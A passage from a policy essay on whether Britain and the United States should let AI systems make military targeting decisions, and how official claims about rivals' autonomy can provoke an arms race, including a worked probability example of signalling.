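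Preparation also reduces what a rival can gain by removing humans from targeting decisions first. Britain's ability to remove them can therefore help keep humans in those decisions, provided Britain uses it only in response. This is the best argument for the policy Carns described, and it is especially strong for countries with slow procurement, which can't expect to build and test the necessary software after a war has started.

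The word "default" on the slides matters for the same reason. A capability held in reserve gives a rival little reason to delegate targeting decisions first, but routine delegation means that Britain has already done so. Commanders also need to practise with people in charge to keep that option, and the training of Patriot crews before 2003 neglected such practice.

Supporters of early delegation can reply that a reserve is not enough, because a single lost battle might destroy the headquarters and factories needed for a response. This is a serious argument for a small country next to a large enemy, but a weaker one for the United States, which has an ocean on either side and nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. Spreading out and protecting the headquarters may also be a better solution, since firing faster doesn't make a building harder to hit.

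### How official belief in a race can help create one

In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The attack in Zaporizhzhia a month later made the accusation more plausible in Russia's case. The public evidence on China is mixed, because many of its military writers want humans to stay in command. If American officials are too pessimistic about China, they may delegate targeting decisions to machines in response to Chinese delegation that hasn't happened.

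Foreign governments also hear what officials tell their own public. By 30 May the Russian state outlet Вести.ru had reported, in *СМИ рассказали, в какой стране могут разрешить ИИ выбирать цели на войне*, that Britain was considering whether to let AI make decisions about strikes. The article mentioned that Carns wanted people to be involved, but it also repeated his explanation that adversaries don't care whether there is a human in the chain. Russian readers would have recognised themselves as the adversaries.

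A remark like this can change a rival's decision even if it is only weak evidence. Suppose a rival is 60 per cent sure that Britain will hold back, and will hold back too only if it is at least 47 per cent sure of this, as in the two-period example. Suppose also that 80 per cent of governments planning to delegate would make such a remark, and 40 per cent of those that would rather hold back would too. After hearing it, the rival should be only about 43 per cent sure that Britain will hold back. It therefore delegates, and British officials take this as confirming what they said.

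A reassuring statement doesn't repair the damage so easily, because a government that plans to delegate also has good reason to make one. If governments are equally likely to promise restraint whether or not they plan to delegate, a rival learns nothing about their plans from the promise. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop has this weakness, and the leaked doctrine makes it worse. Earlier editions of the doctrine had appeared online, but the Pentagon kept the new one from the public. That left foreign governments to learn about its plans for autonomy from a news report that put the warnings about over-reliance further down the page.

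Semafor reported in June that other NATO countries were also debating whether to relax their limits. If each country cites its allies' adversaries or plans as a reason to do so, a shared assumption can look like several independent judgments.

Officials' words can explain only so much. Russia developed self-targeting drones largely because Ukraine was jamming its radio links, and it would probably have done so even if no British minister had mentioned the subject. Suspicion is more likely to matter between the United States and China, which are not fighting each other and have much less direct evidence of how the other's weapons work. The Korea Times reported that security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on military AI. Each government could usefully start by saying publicly what it would do if the other kept people in charge of the decision to fire.
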